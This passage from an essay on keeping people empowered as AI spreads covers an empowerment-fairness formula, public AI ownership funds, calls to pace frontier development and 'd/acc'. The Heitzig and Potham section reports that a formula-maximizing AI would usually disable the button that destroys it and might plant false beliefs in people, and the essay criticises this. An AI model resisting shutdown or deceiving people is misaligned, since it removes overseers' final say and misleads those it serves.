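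The researchers also tried training the assistant to increase both the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant had disempowered the bystander, this training improved the bystander's position in 52% and made no significant difference in the others. But the user got less done, so users would have a reason to prefer an assistant trained to empower only them.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, extend the idea to whole populations. They measure a person's power by how likely she is to attain each of many possible goals, which avoids the problem with the lamp. They then combine everyone's power so that the people with least count most:

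P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

I is one person's power in bits, the sum runs over everybody, and a larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. If ξ is 1 and two people have 2 bits each, P is 1. If one of them has all 4 bits and the other has none, P falls to about −0.1. With ξ at 3, no gain in power for seven people with one bit each could justify taking away another person's last bit.

The work is theoretical, and some of the behaviour it predicts is reassuring. The AI would avoid overwhelming people with options, ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, and usually let people pause it. But in most versions of the model it would disable the button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that led them to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this behaviour is undesirable,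 since the AI would do these things only when they increased people's total power as the formula measures it. But an AI could maximize this formula and still leave people disempowered by the definition used here, because people who can't switch off an AI don't have the final say.

Open weights make it easier for a user to get an assistant that is loyal to her, but harder to ensure that it treats other people fairly. With her own copy, she can stop advertisers from influencing its advice. She can also remove whatever the developer added to protect bystanders, and she may well want to, because that protection puts her at some disadvantage.

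### Who owns the machines

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) attributes the harm of automation to a few people keeping the gains, rather than to the technology. The essay calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and poorly tested, and asks why people question the automation of office work when they accepted the automation of factory work. On this view, losing a job to a machine would be much less of a disaster if everyone owned a share of the machines.

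Keep The Future Human collects several ways to share control of AI and the income from it. Governments or non-profits could develop AI themselves, under democratic oversight. AI companies could pay royalties to the people whose writing and pictures they train on, an idea called "data dignity". Governments could also put part of the tax they collect from AI companies into a fund that buys shares in those companies and pays everyone a dividend. Since only some governments can tax AI companies, the paper also mentions a more radical version, a single fund that all humans own jointly.

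The size of these payments depends on when the buying starts. Suppose a country of 50 million people has AI companies that make $1 trillion a year in profit. If the companies paid out all their profits, a fund with 20% of the shares would receive $200 billion, or $4,000 per person. But a fund that buys 1% of the shares each year would take 20 years to reach 20%. If people lose their influence within five to ten years, as Todd estimated, the fund would pay only $1,000 to $2,000 per person by then. Royalties could be even smaller. A company that paid $10 billion a year to a billion people would give each of them $10.

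Public ownership could also make people less powerful. A government that relies on AI profits needs its citizens less, as Drago and Laine warn, and one that also owns the AI may not need them at all. A law that sends the money to citizens first would help, because the government would have to tax some of it back and would still depend on their consent. But a government with no other reason to listen to voters could repeal that law. The arrangement is safest if strong democratic institutions exist before the money arrives, as they did in Norway.

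Dividends also don't give people a say in what AI does. Public compute might, if the government gave every citizen the same number of hours on its machines. Zuckerberg's planned auction would instead sell extra compute to the highest bidders, which he says will direct it to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". But a bid reflects wealth as well as need. A father with $20 to spare might want an hour of compute to study his daughter's rare disease, and a trading firm might pay $200 for the same hour to gain a slight advantage over a rival. The auction would come closer to doing what Zuckerberg expects if people owned capital more equally.

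Ownership and openness help each other in some ways. Public machines would let people run open models too large for a home computer, and open models would keep the public from depending on one company's service. But free models shift profits from AI developers to the owners of chips, so a fund that held only shares in AI developers could lose much of its value. Royalties would also be hard to collect, because nobody can bill everyone who runs a copy at home.

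### How fast, and in what order

Buying shares, changing taxes and retraining workers all take years, so whether they work depends partly on how fast AI improves. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), 1,324 people had signed it, including Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories worried that strong competition and AI that does AI research would together make progress too fast to manage.

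They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is a modest request, because the tools would make it possible to slow down without committing anyone to do so. Aguirre, who wants governments to stop before superhuman AI, argues that waiting does little harm compared with rushing, because a mistake could be final, while almost everyone would still get the benefits later. The exceptions include people who die of a disease that AI might have cured.

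Zuckerberg objects that rivals won't wait, and he considers even a two-month lead extremely valuable. This is a strong argument against one country slowing down alone, but the letter's signatories asked for an international effort. Aguirre argues that a race between the United States and China only determines which of them "superintelligence gets first", since neither could control it. He wants the US government to spend the money on controllable systems instead, including security mechanisms built into chips. These mechanisms could also help countries check that others were keeping to an agreement.

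Open models make pacing harder. If the best open models are four months behind the best closed ones and only the closed laboratories pause, open developers could catch up in about four months, provided they can make progress without a stronger model to learn from. The closed laboratories would then be under great pressure to resume. An agreement would therefore have to include the companies that publish weights, and they would have to join before publishing, because a release can't be undone.

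Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses on the order in which technologies arrive. His "d/acc" proposal is to speed up technologies that defend people and keep power decentralized, so that they are ready before the more dangerous ones. For example, better ventilation in public buildings would slow the spread of a new virus, whoever made it, without giving anyone a weapon.

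The order in which attacks and defences arrive matters because defences can take much longer to put in place than attacks take to spread. Suppose a hospital needs three years to replace its vulnerable scanners, and criminals get a new hacking ability six months after the first laboratory has it. To be ready in time, the hospital would have to start two and a half years before the laboratory finished its model. If it waited for the finished model to prove the danger, it would be exposed for two and a half years.

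Openness is useful for purely defensive technology, which protects more people as it spreads. A program that finds security holes also helps attackers, so d/acc would favour giving defenders a head start, which Mowshowitz also wants.

A more basic objection is that defence against attackers doesn't stop replacement. Ventilation and secure computers would not have stopped the imagined city from laying off 5,500 employees. Aguirre's chapter partly answers this, because some of the technologies he wants to speed up would help people make decisions together. AI could trace where a claim came from, mediate disputes, or let councillors query a system that has gathered the views of every resident. The council might have learned from such a system which rules were hurting families, as it once did from the city's clerks. If the system's code were open, residents could check that nobody had adjusted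 its answers to suit the largest AI operator. But it could not put pressure on the council as the clerks could by threatening to strike.
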